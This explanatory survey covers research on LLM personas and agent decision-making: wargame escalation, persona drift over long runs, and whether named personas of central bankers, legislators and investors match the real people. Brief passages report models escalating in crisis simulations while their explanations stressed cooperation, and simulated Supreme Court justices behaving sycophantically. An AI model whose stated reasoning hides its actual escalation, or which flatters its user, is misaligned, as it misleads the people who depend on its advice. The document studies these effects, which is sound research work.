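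Two GPT-4 answers, a pair that scored 0.73, both recommended going to the United Nations and talking to the other side. But one also recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer and holding back further troops, while the other recommended spending $200 million on automated defences and authorising flares and sound cannons against militia boats. A president who asked only once might have taken either answer for the adviser's settled view.

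When Shrivastava and colleagues set the temperature to zero and reworded the prompt, the answers differed less, but still more than they would expect from answers with the same meaning. The differences grew when they varied the crisis, the country and the model's role, but they changed all three together, so the result doesn't show the effect of the role alone. The score also compares texts, so two memos could score as quite different even if they led to the same order.

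*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) had six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, choose actions for governments and other organisations in four exercises that students had already played. The models chose the same action as the students in 25–54% of first-round decisions and 16–33% of second-round decisions. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would match the students' 17–33% of the time, about as often as the models' did in the second round.

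Every model also chose more severe actions in the second round, as the students did. The models' explanations nevertheless emphasised cooperation, stability and reducing risk, so someone who read only the explanations could easily have missed the escalation.

A few words in the prompt can reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, had a small model, Mistral-7B, play eight nations over 14 simulated days. Actions scored from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. The average score per nation was 6.37 with the ordinary prompt at a temperature of 1.0. Elbaum and Panter then changed one thing at a time:

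| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for private thoughts on balancing objectives against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask for private thoughts on strategies for de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8%, much less than making it write about how to avoid escalation.

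These are averages over ten runs with one model, and the study didn't measure whether the nations achieved their objectives, so a nation that surrendered everything could have scored very well. None of the added prompts was a persona, but they are a useful baseline for testing one. For example, a test of whether the name of a famously patient diplomat makes an agent calmer should compare it with an instruction to think about de-escalation first.

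### Leaders with and without names

Controlled tests of a particular leader's character are hard to find. Hogan and Brennen (2024) tested simpler personas in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*. The leaders of two fictional countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, were each assigned to be a "dove", who put peace above everything, or a "hawk", who put other national interests first. The frequency of armed conflict depended on the pairing, though Hogan and Brennen warn against trusting the exact probabilities. They contrast this with an earlier wargame study, which concluded that models were poor at taking players' backgrounds into account. The results probably differ partly because a dove persona specifies what to prioritise, whereas a background only implies it.

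In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crises as heads of rival states. President Alpha is young, charismatic, Harvard-educated and anxious not to look weak after early setbacks. Premier Beta rose from humble origins and is cunning, dramatic and unpredictable. Payne based the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1958–1962. The leaders strongly resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev, but the prompts don't name either man.

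The profiles clearly affected what the models wrote. When Gemini played Beta, it justified a nuclear demonstration by citing Beta's reputation for challenging the established order. But Payne reports that each model kept its own style whichever leader it played. Claude escalated steadily and stopped short of all-out nuclear war, Gemini was erratic, and GPT-5.2 was restrained unless there was a deadline.

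The profiles may still have affected decisions. Payne didn't run the same crises without them, and each leader came with a different army and nuclear arsenal, so changing the leader also changed the military position. The games do suggest that replacing an agent's model may change its strategy, even if the persona stays word for word the same.

Deadlines also seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of eight with one. The median of its highest escalation level per game rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

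A study with real names would also be harder to interpret, because a model told to act as Kennedy in a simulated Cuban missile crisis could repeat what he did from its training data. That would not show that it can apply his judgement to a new case.

### Predicting one decision

Most of these results are shifts in average behaviour. Elbaum and Panter's reflection prompt, Hogan and Brennen's hawks and doves, and Leon and colleagues' groups of characters all changed, or may have changed, how often something happened. A user can predict a single decision only if the agent makes the same choice nearly every time in that situation.

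In *LUDOBENCH*, Jain and Kumar (2026) gave six models 480 positions from the board game Ludo and asked for one move in each. The models chose the moves themselves, whereas Licato and colleagues had software choose them in PERIL. Each model played every position without a persona and with each of four short style instructions, such as to play aggressively or safely. On a scale where 1 means the moves fully matched the persona, most scores were between 0.3 and 0.5.

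Only two of the 24 combinations of model and persona had a strong effect: Qwen-Plus with the "greedy" persona, at 0.83, and Qwen-2.5-7B with the aggressive persona, at 0.93. But the score excludes illegal moves, which Qwen-2.5-7B made about 39% of the time even without a persona. Jain and Kumar suggest that the greedy persona worked best overall because it named a concrete goal, advancing towards home, which anchored the model's behaviour.

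Telling Claude 3.5 Haiku to play safely seemed to backfire. When it could either capture an opponent's piece or move to a safe square, it captured 66% of the time without a persona and 88% with the instruction to play safely. There were only 40 such positions, and with so many combinations tested, one reversal of this size could be chance. But it is a good reason to check the direction of an effect before relying on it.

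A few results in the other studies are nearly consistent enough to predict the outcome of a single run. When Llama's players could see the payoffs, they reached the green equilibrium in 99.5% of green scenarios with personas and 93.2% without them, so knowing the model is enough to make the prediction. The clearest case that depends on personas is Qwen2.5-32B in the tragedy scenarios, where the equilibrium occurred in 0 of 60 runs with personas and 54 of 60 without. This result can be used to predict what the group will do but not what any one player will choose, and it applies to one model with one set of prompts.

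An agent's past behavior can also be a poor guide to what it will do under a deadline. In one of Payne's games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns, often doing less than it had announced. On turn 19, Gemini cited that pattern and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accidents then turned into all-out nuclear war. If the bakery owner has only seen her agent negotiate patiently with no time limit, she should also test it with a supplier whose offer expires that night.

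## Keeping a persona's strategy steady over a long run

The bakery's agent has so far made one decision at a time. Now suppose the owner puts it in charge of a credit line. Every Monday for two years, it reads the accounts and decides whether to borrow more, wait or repay, and each choice changes the accounts it reads the next Monday. The owner wants a persona with persistence, meaning one that keeps governing decisions over many steps. A good result on a single loan offer is weak evidence of persistence.

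Two years of weekly decisions is 104 decisions. If the agent departed from its persona at random 5% of the time, it would do so about five times, and its chance of never departing from it would be about 0.5%. The owner could tolerate five isolated lapses, but in a linked series one lapse can lead to others, because the agent later reads about it.

### Why a persona can fade

As a run gets longer, the persona text makes up a smaller share of the text the model reads. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play eight named fictional characters, including Michael Scott and HAL 9000, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The models' answers to a personality questionnaire gradually moved away from the characters' profiles and towards those of the same models without a persona. This happened faster when users asked for practical help, such as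 recipes and travel plans, than when they interviewed the character about itself. All the dialogues fitted comfortably within the models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in), so the persona text was still there. The study measured answers, not strategic decisions, but the bakery agent's Monday tasks are much more like requests for practical help than interviews with Warren Buffett about himself.

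Repeating the persona helps somewhat. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns in which models played students with ADHD. Without intervention, the students' average symptom score, as rated by other models, fell from 27.5 to 7.6 out of 54. Repeating the whole persona slowed the later decline by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22–27%. The best method used another model to identify which behaviours had faded and write a correction, which slowed the decline by 87%. For the bakery, the correction might be, "You have borrowed three weeks running without testing a 30% fall in sales."

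The agent's own earlier actions also become part of its context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the term self-conditioning for the effect of a model's earlier errors on its later steps. Its researchers judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures they read in three sets of agent tasks fit this pattern, though they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents that managed a stock portfolio with a fixed goal, such as maximising profit. Newer models mostly resisted direct pressure to abandon the goal, but many drifted when their context included a simulation in which the goals had switched. An earlier study with the trading simulation, *Technical Report* (2025), found that agents drifted less when the prompt stressed that the assigned goal was their only one. A persona may be harder to keep steady, since a character is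 more complex than a single goal.

Random variation makes this worse. Suppose that in week 3 the agent borrows in half of all runs and waits in the other half. In week 4, it sees a larger debt and a reason to repay only in the runs where it borrowed. By week 50, the bakeries in the two groups of runs may be quite different.

### The pull of the default character

When a persona fades, something has to replace it, and the obvious candidate is the helpful Assistant that post-training created. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a way to measure how far a model is from that character. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They did the same for the models' ordinary answers. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two averages:

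v = (average activation of the default Assistant) − (average activation across the roles).

Projecting a new answer's activations onto v gives the answer's position along v. Answers near one end resemble the default Assistant's, and consultants' and reviewers' answers fall there too. Answers from bards and ghosts fall near the other end.

Lu and colleagues then tracked the models' positions during conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, but moved away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variance in the models' positions, but only about 10% of the variance in how far they had moved since their previous answer.

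These models had no assigned persona, so the experiment measured drift away from the default character. It did not test strategic decisions. The results do suggest that routine work keeps a model close to its default character. Regularly processing accounts and bank statements could therefore pull an assigned persona back towards the Assistant, though this is an inference.

An adviser persona may differ little from the model's default Assistant. For Llama 3.3 70B, "strategic" and "patient" were among the traits closest to that default. If the owner asks for Buffett's patience and gets 104 patient decisions, the persona may not have caused them. A fading persona would be easier to notice with a bolder character like Bezos.

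Lu and colleagues also tested activation capping, which corrects a model's activations whenever they move too far from the Assistant end. It cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without hurting performance on standard tests. Capping steadies the default character, so it could easily work against a persona the owner wants to keep.

The default character can also change during a long run. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied a real coding session of 9,643 agent steps at 12 points and asked each copy unrelated questions. After the session, 17 of 23 models sounded noticeably less like their usual assistant than they did after meaningless filler of the same length. For example, a model that would normally say it had no favourite programming language chose Python. The change often appeared early and didn't build up steadily, and compressing the context didn't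 reliably undo it. The owner's no-persona baseline therefore has to run as long as the run with the persona.

An agent can also lose its persona because the software stops sending it. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated an always-on agent called Paul, based on Claude Opus 4.5, that had begun to talk about Paul as somebody else. Its software included the persona in the system prompt when a session started but left it out whenever the session resumed. In a reconstruction, 37 of 40 sessions showed signs of the failure, compared with none of 20 when the software sent the persona every time. A single automated status check could trigger the failure, whereas a friendly exchange with a person kept Paul in character in all 20 sessions that included one.

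The failure could go unnoticed. Of 18 agents that seemed to have recovered, only one still identified itself as Paul when asked, compared with all 17 in the control group. If a persona seems to have faded, its owner should check the actual requests before blaming the model.

### A hundred days of trading

*THEATRON* is the most direct test of whether personas persist in decisions. Its three personas are descriptions of investor types. The overconfident investor trusts its own judgement and trades too much, the loss-averse investor feels losses more strongly than gains, and the herding investor follows the crowd.

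Each agent traded either Apple or Tesla shares for 102 trading days, from January to May 2025. Every day it saw the price, the news, any company filings and the result of its previous decision, then chose to buy, hold or sell. The return from each decision was

r = g × ln(next day's price / today's price),

where g is +1 for buying, 0 for holding and −1 for selling. If the price goes from $100 to $102, buying earns about 2%, selling loses about 2%, and holding earns nothing. Each position lasts one day. Selling is therefore a bet that the price will fall, and holding means staying out of the market.

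The researchers used four models: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They presented each persona in three ways: as a plain description, with one worked example, or with an instruction to reason step by step. They ran every combination five times, for 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 360 trajectories, plus 40 without a persona.

Under the plain descriptions, the personas changed what the agents did. Returns differed significantly from the no-persona baseline in 21 of 24 comparisons, and actions differed significantly in all 24. For two of the personas, the changes mostly went in the intended direction. Overconfident agents bought or sold 22.5 to 96.5 percentage points more often than the baseline, and herding agents followed the latest price movement 32 to 67 points more often. Actions also differed significantly from the baseline in all 12 comparisons on a biotechnology share and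 in all 12 on Apple during a later period. Apple's price rose by 30.5% in that period, after falling by 17.4% in the original one.

These effects mostly held when the personas' descriptions were reworded. The researchers wrote two new versions of each description and compared them with the originals. Changing the persona made more difference than rewording it in 15 of 16 comparisons, including all eight that concerned actions. Wording still had an effect. When Qwen3-8B traded Apple shares, two runs with the same wording differed on 9% of days, two wordings of the same persona on 32%, and two different personas on 58%.

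The loss-averse persona was the least reliable. Relative to the baseline, it made agents hold more often after a loss than after a gain in only two of the eight combinations of model and stock. In five it had the opposite effect, by 22 to 62 points, and in the other it made no difference. With at most five runs per combination, the smallest possible p-value was 0.0625, so none of these results could have been statistically significant. The five reversals all reached that minimum, which means that all five runs in each showed the opposite effect.

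The phrase "quick to lock in profits" in the investor's description may be partly responsible, since it gives a reason to stay out after a *gain*. The plain prompt also left out that selling was a bet on a fall. In the later Apple period, two models with this persona held on more than 93% of days, while Qwen3-14B sold on 77%. Selling may have seemed safe, but it was a bet against a rising share.

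### How far apart the personas are

To judge persistence, *THEATRON* compares the differences between personas with the differences between repeated runs of one persona:

distance ratio = average distance between runs of different personas / average distance between runs of the same persona.

For actions, the distance between two runs is the share of days on which they made different choices. Here is a small invented example from the bakery, with two runs of two personas over five weeks:

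| Run | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffett, run 1 | Wait | Wait | Wait | Wait | Borrow |
| Buffett, run 2 | Wait | Wait | Wait | Borrow | Borrow |
| Bezos, run 1 | Borrow | Borrow | Wait | Borrow | Borrow |
| Bezos, run 2 | Borrow | Borrow | Borrow | Borrow | Wait |

The two Buffett runs differ in one week of five, a distance of 0.2, and the two Bezos runs differ in two, a distance of 0.4. The average distance within a persona is therefore 0.3. The four pairs of one Buffett run and one Bezos run have distances of 0.6, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.8, which average 0.7. The ratio of between-persona to within-persona distance is 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3.

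Now suppose that Bezos borrows every week in both runs. His two runs become identical, so the average distance within a persona drops to 0.1. The average distance between the personas is still 0.7, so the ratio rises to 7. By this measure the personas are now three times as distinct, but only because Bezos has stopped responding to the accounts, which is action collapse.

The same thing happened in *THEATRON*. Gemini's overconfident investor, given the plain description, bought Tesla on all 102 days in all five runs, regardless of news or price changes. Each run lost 9.05%, matching the fall in the share price over the period (in logarithmic terms). Yet the ratio for Gemini's actions on Tesla was 4.2, which looks healthy. Across 20 combinations of model, method and stock, the ratio for returns also tended to be higher when actions were less varied (a correlation of −0.72).

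An overconfident investor should sometimes bet confidently on a fall, because in the description it acts on signals and rarely second-guesses itself. The lack of second-guessing could only partly explain why it would keep buying.

Identical runs don't always mean collapse. In the later Apple period, all five of Gemini's herding runs made the same decisions, but those decisions changed from day to day and followed the price 95% of the time. Repetition also doesn't have to come from the persona. *DeLoop* (2026), a study of long-running agents, found that Qwen3-8B tried to repeat a call it had already made in about 70% of tasks on one benchmark. The rate hardly changed when software blocked the repeated call and returned the earlier result.

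The opposite failure is unstable switching, in which the agent varies its actions but follows no consistent policy. GPT-5.4-mini, playing an overconfident investor, traded Apple stock in five runs with the same prompt, prices and news, and its final returns ranged from a loss of 27.3% to a gain of 11.7%. Some of that spread comes from trading more often, because without a persona the same model mostly held and so had less chance to diverge. Even so, an owner who saw only the best run would have been badly misled about how this persona performs.

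### What examples, reasoning and training repaired

The worked example showed every persona the same mixed news. In it, the overconfident investor bought, the loss-averse one held and the herding one sold. The next table shows how much the overconfident investor's final return varied under each method, as a standard deviation in percentage points over five runs:

| Model and stock | Plain description | Worked example | Step-by-step reasoning |
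|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, Apple | 15.4 | 10.3 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Tesla | 22.0 | 23.1 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, Tesla | 2.0 | 15.4 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Tesla | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Reasoning made GPT's runs more alike and Qwen3-8B's much less alike. Neither reasoning nor the worked example stopped Gemini from buying every day. The example raised Gemini's action ratio on Apple from 4.6 to 11.2, which could be mistaken for an improvement without a count of the actions. The example's content also mattered. Replacing it with one based on better news changed 23.5% of decisions on average, and one based on worse news changed 20.1%.

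The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B (trained it further) on 2,202 examples of how each investor would act. Its overconfident investor then made more varied choices, but its loss-averse investor now held every time. The model learned this from its examples, since 813 of the 816 labels for the loss-averse persona were "hold" and none was "sell".

Fine-tuning on better data might give a better result. *Point of Order* (2025), which simulated participants in civic debates, found that fine-tuned personas drifted less than prompted ones over long simulations. Average drift in how recognisable each speaker was fell from 0.128 with prompting to 0.080 with fine-tuning, and drift was lower in 12 of 18 comparisons. However, a speaker can remain recognisable and still change their vote, so lower drift on this measure doesn't necessarily mean steadier decisions.

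### Game characters that kept their routines

*One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (Hong, 2026) describes a life-simulation game in which a language model converts each character's description into a list of numbers once. A small neural network then takes those numbers as input at every step and chooses an activity, such as work, rest or socialising.

In a test with eight characters and four personas, the characters kept their routines for 30 minutes. Each made 119 to 291 decisions, compared with 128 in a training episode. A work-oriented persona mainly worked in 17 of the 30 minutes, while a social one mainly socialised in 15 and moved among five kinds of activity. A third persona mainly rested in all 30. Hong counts this as persistence, but it might equally be action collapse, and one run without a change in circumstances isn't enough to tell which.

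The network has no memory of the conversation, so a growing transcript can't weaken the persona's influence. It was also trained on an objective that rewarded behaviour that revealed its persona. Without that objective, a program's success at matching unseen personas to their behaviour fell from 17.0% to 1.7%, or chance level, while the average task reward rose from 104.1 to 118.4. A bakery owner who watched only profits could therefore fail to notice that her agent had stopped following its persona.

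The comparison with *THEATRON* is limited because its characters choose from 20 simple actions and never have to interpret a loan offer. The owner can copy its practice of showing the model the persona at every decision.

### Checks for a long run

The owner can test her agent on two years of old accounts before she gives it the credit line. The sales figures and interest rates should be the same in every run, but the debt has to depend on the agent's own decisions. She might do ten full runs with the persona and ten without it. She should also compare the decisions week by week and compute the distance ratio, because final profits alone won't show whether the persona kept affecting the agent's decisions.

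Next she should count how often the agent takes each action in a run and how often it switches between actions. If the Bezos persona borrows in all 104 weeks, it has collapsed, even if the ratio is good. If it borrows 20 times in one run and 80 in another, she can't predict what it will do with real money. It also helps to count the first and last six months separately, because a persona that fades halfway through can still have a reasonable average.

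The counts can't show whether the agent is responding to events, so she also needs to change some of those events. She could rerun the two years with a 30% fall in sales from week 40. Suppose the Bezos agent borrows in 60% of the remaining weeks in the original run and 25% in the rerun. She can compare that drop of 35 percentage points with the change in the agent without a persona. A bold character may reasonably cut back less than the default agent, but if it borrows as often as before, it is ignoring the accounts.

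Finally, she can use Ding and colleagues' method and copy the agent's session at week 90. She gives 20 copies the persona again and another 20 an irrelevant note of the same length, then shows all of them the same accounts. The note serves as a control, because Ding and colleagues found signs that almost any interruption can partly reset a model's manner. If the reminded copies borrow noticeably more often than the others, the persona had faded by week 90, and she should give it to the agent again every Monday.

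## Judging whether the advice matches the named person

Suppose the bakery's agent passes all these checks, and every Monday it writes a memo that begins, "Warren Buffett would wait." Whether that is true matters if the owner relies on Buffett's judgement in cases her own rules don't cover, or if she shows the memo to her bank, but not if she only needs a cautious agent.

### Five levels of fidelity

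A persona can match a person in some respects and not in others:

| Level | Question about a Buffett persona |
|---|---|
| Voice | Does it sound like him? |
| Biographical knowledge | Does it know what he bought, and when? |
| Stated opinions | Does it say the same things about debt as he has said? |
| Recorded decisions | Given the facts of an old deal, does it decide as he did? |
| New decisions | Given a deal it can't have read about, does it decide as he would? |

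Success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next, because a model can usually achieve the first by easier means. It can imitate the person's voice with a few folksy phrases, and it can list every company he bought without reproducing how he weighed the alternatives. People also act against their stated opinions, and in *ANIMASK*, characters' very high interview scores didn't predict their choices.

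With recorded decisions, the easier means is memory. Suppose a model remembers a share m of a person's decisions from its training text and predicts the rest with accuracy g. Then

accuracy on the record = m + (1 − m) × g.

Suppose a model is tested on the named person's past decisions, each with two options. If it has memorized 60% of them and guesses at random on the rest, it will be right 80% of the time. On new two-option decisions it will have to guess every time, so it will be right 50% of the time.

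### Central bankers: good likenesses, weak votes

In *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, Helm and Dassori (2026) tested the same named personas at several of these levels. They simulated 17 of the 19 sitting members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Each persona combined GPT-4o-mini with a biography and a retrieval system that added the member's most relevant past statements to the prompt.

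To test whether the personas sounded like the real people, the researchers gave each one the opening words of a real statement and let it finish the sentence. Helm, Chen and McGuinness (2025) had used this method on American legislators in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*. A program then tried to tell the real endings from the generated ones, scored on a scale where 0 means it couldn't and 1 means it always could. Personas given only a biography scored about 0.5, while those given three retrieved statements averaged 0.23. Two samples of the same member's real statements scored 0.15, so 0.23 left little room for improvement.

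Helm and Dassori also ranked the personas from most inclined to raise rates to most inclined to cut them. The order roughly matched the members' reputations, with a rank correlation of 0.63 (1 would be the same order). However, averaging the members' own statements, without personas, did equally well.

The personas' decisions were much worse. When they voted on raising, holding or cutting rates, the result matched the committee's decision at 53% of 32 meetings from 2022 to 2025. Always predicting "hold" would have been right 47% of the time, and repeating the previous decision 78%. In a less direct method, the personas answered general questions about monetary policy, and a program scored how far the answers leaned towards higher rates and used the average score to predict the decision. These predictions were right 69% of the time but missed all six cuts. For meetings after the model's training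 data ended, they were no better than always predicting "hold".

The index did contain some information about the future. Its correlation with the level of interest rates rose from 0.42 to 0.84 when the researchers compared it with the rate eight meetings later. It also caught two of the seven changes of course, while a forecast that repeats the last decision would miss all seven. The personas may therefore have picked up which way members were leaning, even though they predicted the committee's next decision poorly.

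### Remembering the answer

Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) report much higher accuracy in *FOMC In Silico*. Their GPT-4o personas of committee members received the economic data available before each meeting, discussed it and voted. Over 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026, the simulation got the direction right 91% of the time, while a forecast of no change would have been right 66% of the time.

But GPT-4o's training data included accounts of most of these meetings. When Kazinnik and Sinclair asked it for each decision without giving it any data, it got 97.2% right. Memory could explain this score. Recalling all 196 decisions made before its training data ended in October 2023, and answering "no change" for the 22 after that, would give 212 correct answers out of 218, or 97.2%.

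Kazinnik and Sinclair give two reasons to think the simulation wasn't just retrieving these answers. Nine of its ten largest errors came at meetings whose outcome the model could recall. Its average error was also about the same for meetings before the cutoff (8.2 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point) as for those after it (9.1). The first reason is fairly persuasive, since a model retrieving answers should do well on the meetings whose outcome it could recall.

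The second is weaker than it looks, because the later meetings were also easier to predict. The Fed cut rates at six of those 22 meetings, by 1.75 percentage points in total, and never raised them. A forecast of no change would have been wrong by 8.0 basis points on average, slightly better than the simulation. Before the cutoff, the same forecast would have been wrong by about 13.1 basis points. The simulation therefore had a clear advantage over this forecast only when the model could have known the answer. Twenty-two meetings in a quiet period are too few to prove that memory was responsible, but they give little reason to trust the 91%.

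The first two forecasts recorded before a meeting were both wrong. The simulation predicted a rate cut in April 2026 and a rise in June, but the Fed held rates both times. A corrected version of the software got both right, but it was run after the outcomes were known.

Neither study scored the individual members' votes, so even a perfect result wouldn't have shown that the Powell persona votes like Powell. A committee can also be accurate without named members. In *FedSight AI* (2025), Hou, Rao and colleagues used three unnamed types, such as "Regional Pragmatists", and predicted 15 of 16 decisions from 2023 and 2024. Always predicting "hold" would have got nine right. Their agents also saw the odds implied by financial markets, which may explain much of their accuracy, and some of the meetings took place before the end of GPT-4o's training data. The comparison with the named committees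 is therefore loose, but it shows why a test of a named persona needs an unnamed expert as a control.

### Legislators and judges

The European Parliament allows a cleaner test because it publishes how each member voted. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, had models play 710 named members in 47 votes from 2024. All the votes took place after the stated training cutoff of the Llama models. The models read speeches about each proposal, with the speakers' names and parties removed, and then voted for it, voted against it or abstained.

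The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a weighted F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.793, compared with 0.666 for always predicting "for". The model probably hadn't read about these decisions, and the score reflects how well it predicted individuals' votes, not just the whole chamber's result.

The names contributed little of it. In a separate experiment with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

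| Information about the member | Score |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "for") | 0.666 |
| Name | 0.681 |
| Name and national party | 0.722 |
| Name and all attributes, including party, country and age | 0.728 |

Most of the gain came from giving the model the politician's party. Kreutner and colleagues didn't test the party without the name, so the name may have added nothing once the party was given. A name might help more with a larger model, which might contain more information about each politician, or with someone as famous as Warren Buffett, since few members of the European Parliament are that well known. Still, an owner who gets good predictions from a named persona should check whether one fact about the person would have produced them.

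Simulated judges are harder to score. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) simulated the questions that named US Supreme Court justices ask lawyers, so that lawyers could practise. Readers often found the questions realistic, and the questions covered most of the legal issues raised in the real hearings. But the simulated justices asked too few kinds of question, and they were sycophantic. The researchers tested for sycophancy by having the lawyer do something outrageous, such as abandon his own case and argue for the other side, to see whether the justice would object. Checking the questions only for realism would have missed both faults. The study also tested only questions, so it can't show whether a simulated justice would decide a case like the real one.

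### Investors: returns are not fidelity

In *GuruAgents*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts based on Warren Buffett, Benjamin Graham, Joel Greenblatt, and two finance scholars, Edward Altman and Joseph Piotroski, who devised well-known formulas for judging companies. Each prompt gives the person's principles and tone of voice, and the Buffett and Graham prompts also include quotations. In a fixed sequence, GPT-4o calls tools that calculate figures such as debt and profit margins, scores each company with set weights, and turns the scores into a portfolio. The agents chose among NASDAQ-100 companies and traded quarterly from late 2023 to mid-2025.

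The portfolios differed in ways that suit the prompts. The Buffett agent kept investing in a few large companies, such as Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, while the Piotroski agent replaced many of its holdings every quarter. Kim and colleagues report that the Buffett agent's portfolio grew by 42.2% a year, much faster than both stock indexes.

That number is probably wrong. The same results table includes average daily returns, which allow a rough check:

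annual growth ≈ exp(mean − variance / 2) − 1,

where the mean and variance are those of the annualised returns.

| Portfolio | Published annual growth | Growth implied by daily returns | Return per unit of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffett agent | 42.2% | 27.5% | 1.40 |
| Piotroski agent | 30.9% | 20.4% | 1.14 |
| Graham agent | 28.7% | 19.0% | 1.01 |
| Altman agent | 25.7% | 17.1% | 0.96 |
| Greenblatt agent | 19.4% | 13.0% | 0.87 |
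| NASDAQ-100 | 29.4% | 29.6% | 1.32 |
| S&P 500 | 26.3% | 26.6% | 1.47 |

The check works for the two indexes but not for any of the agents. The calculation for the agents probably treated a year as 365 trading days, when it has about 252. For the Buffett agent, 1.275^(365/252) ≈ 1.422, which matches the published 42.2%. If that is the cause, the Buffett agent did slightly worse than the NASDAQ-100, and the other four did worse than both indexes. Even on the published figures, the S&P 500 had a higher return for its risk (the Sharpe ratio, in the last column) than any of the agents.

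Better returns wouldn't have shown fidelity to Buffett anyway. Anyone who held a lot of Nvidia in those years did well, however they reasoned, and a perfect copy of Buffett could have lagged behind the market. Kim and colleagues could have tested fidelity by comparing the agent's holdings with those of Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, which publishes its US shareholdings every quarter, but they didn't. Berkshire sold about two thirds of its Apple shares in 2024 and built up cash. The Buffett agent couldn't have built up cash, because it had to keep 100% of its portfolio in shares. It also favoured Nvidia, which FundaPod's Buffett analyst rejected. The dates and prices were different, so both could be right, but returns can't show which is more like Buffett.

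Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, compared models' trades with a named investor's. They gave four models a profile of Cathie Wood, who runs ARK Invest, and the news from October 2025. None of the models chose her trade. The most profitable imitation came from Qwen3 Max, which bought a Chinese share and made 11.2%, while she made 3.5%. The comparison is weakened by a doubtful record of her trade. The paper's text describes a bet on semiconductor shares, but its table has her buying gold and US government bonds, which would be odd for an investor known for backing new technology.

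### Characters with an answer key

Fiction avoids that problem, because the author decides what a character does. In 2024, *Character is Destiny* introduced LifeChoice, a benchmark that tests how well models predict characters' decisions from the story so far. The weakness is the same as with the central bankers, because a model may have read the book or a summary of it.

*HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses invented characters instead. Each of the 11 characters has 1,000 written memories and a personality profile that the models don't see in the main test. A model reads about a situation, along with some of the character's relevant memories, and picks the character's response from four options. The three wrong options are other characters' responses to the same situation, so all four are sensible things to do. Psychology experts decided which response fitted each character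 best.

All 16 models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when given only an occupation. With memories, the best model (Gemini 3.8 Flash) scored 64.9% on 673 questions. On a smaller set of 150, psychology students with the same information scored 80.8%, and the best model scored 64.0%. Gemini's score on the full set rose to 77.7% when it also saw the character's profile. Much of its difficulty therefore came from having to work out a personality from events.

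This test uses described characters, and its right answers are expert opinions rather than records of what a person did. It still suggests that the bakery owner should give her agent examples of Buffett's past decisions in similar situations as well as his biography. She should also check that the decisions are Buffett's, because accuracy fell below chance when Peng and colleagues supplied another character's memories of a matching situation.

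### Questions the person never faced

Some questions have no known correct answer to check a persona's response against. In *Artificially Intelligent Political Agents* (2024), Buchner had GPT personas of Winston Churchill, Karl Marx and Niccolò Machiavelli debate climate change, an economic recession and topics that readers chose. Buchner concedes that nobody can know what these men would think today, so five readers judged the debates. Most found the language very accurate, and on climate change all five thought the personas had adapted the men's views to the modern issue moderately or very well.

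The readers could only compare the personas with what they already believed about the three men. The question of what a named person would advise is also ambiguous. Churchill's view of a carbon tax might mean the view of the prime minister of 1940 after a short briefing, or the view he would hold if he had lived through the following eighty years. The two views might differ, and no one can determine from Churchill's papers which one the persona should represent.

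The bakery loan raises a milder version of this problem. Buffett has long bought companies with insurance premiums while keeping billions in reserve. To apply his judgement to one shop with $200,000 in savings, a model has to separate the habits that come from his character from those that come from his circumstances.

Circumstances can also make good-sounding advice useless. The Advertising Research Foundation (ARF) and the Marketing Science Institute tested whether AI could adopt executive personas and propose credible strategies. They found limits in how well it handled institutional logic and feasibility, and report that human feedback helped to refine the results. For example, the bakery owner's existing loan might require her to keep a certain amount of cash in the bank. A Buffett persona might tell her to buy her building with that cash, without first asking about the loan as the real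 Buffett presumably would.

### Where the errors come from

**Caricature.** Buchner's readers complained that the simulated Marx said "comrades" too often, in almost every sentence according to one reader. This is only tiresome in a debate, but if a model exaggerates Buffett's dislike of debt in the same way, the agent it advises will turn down loans that the real Buffett would take.

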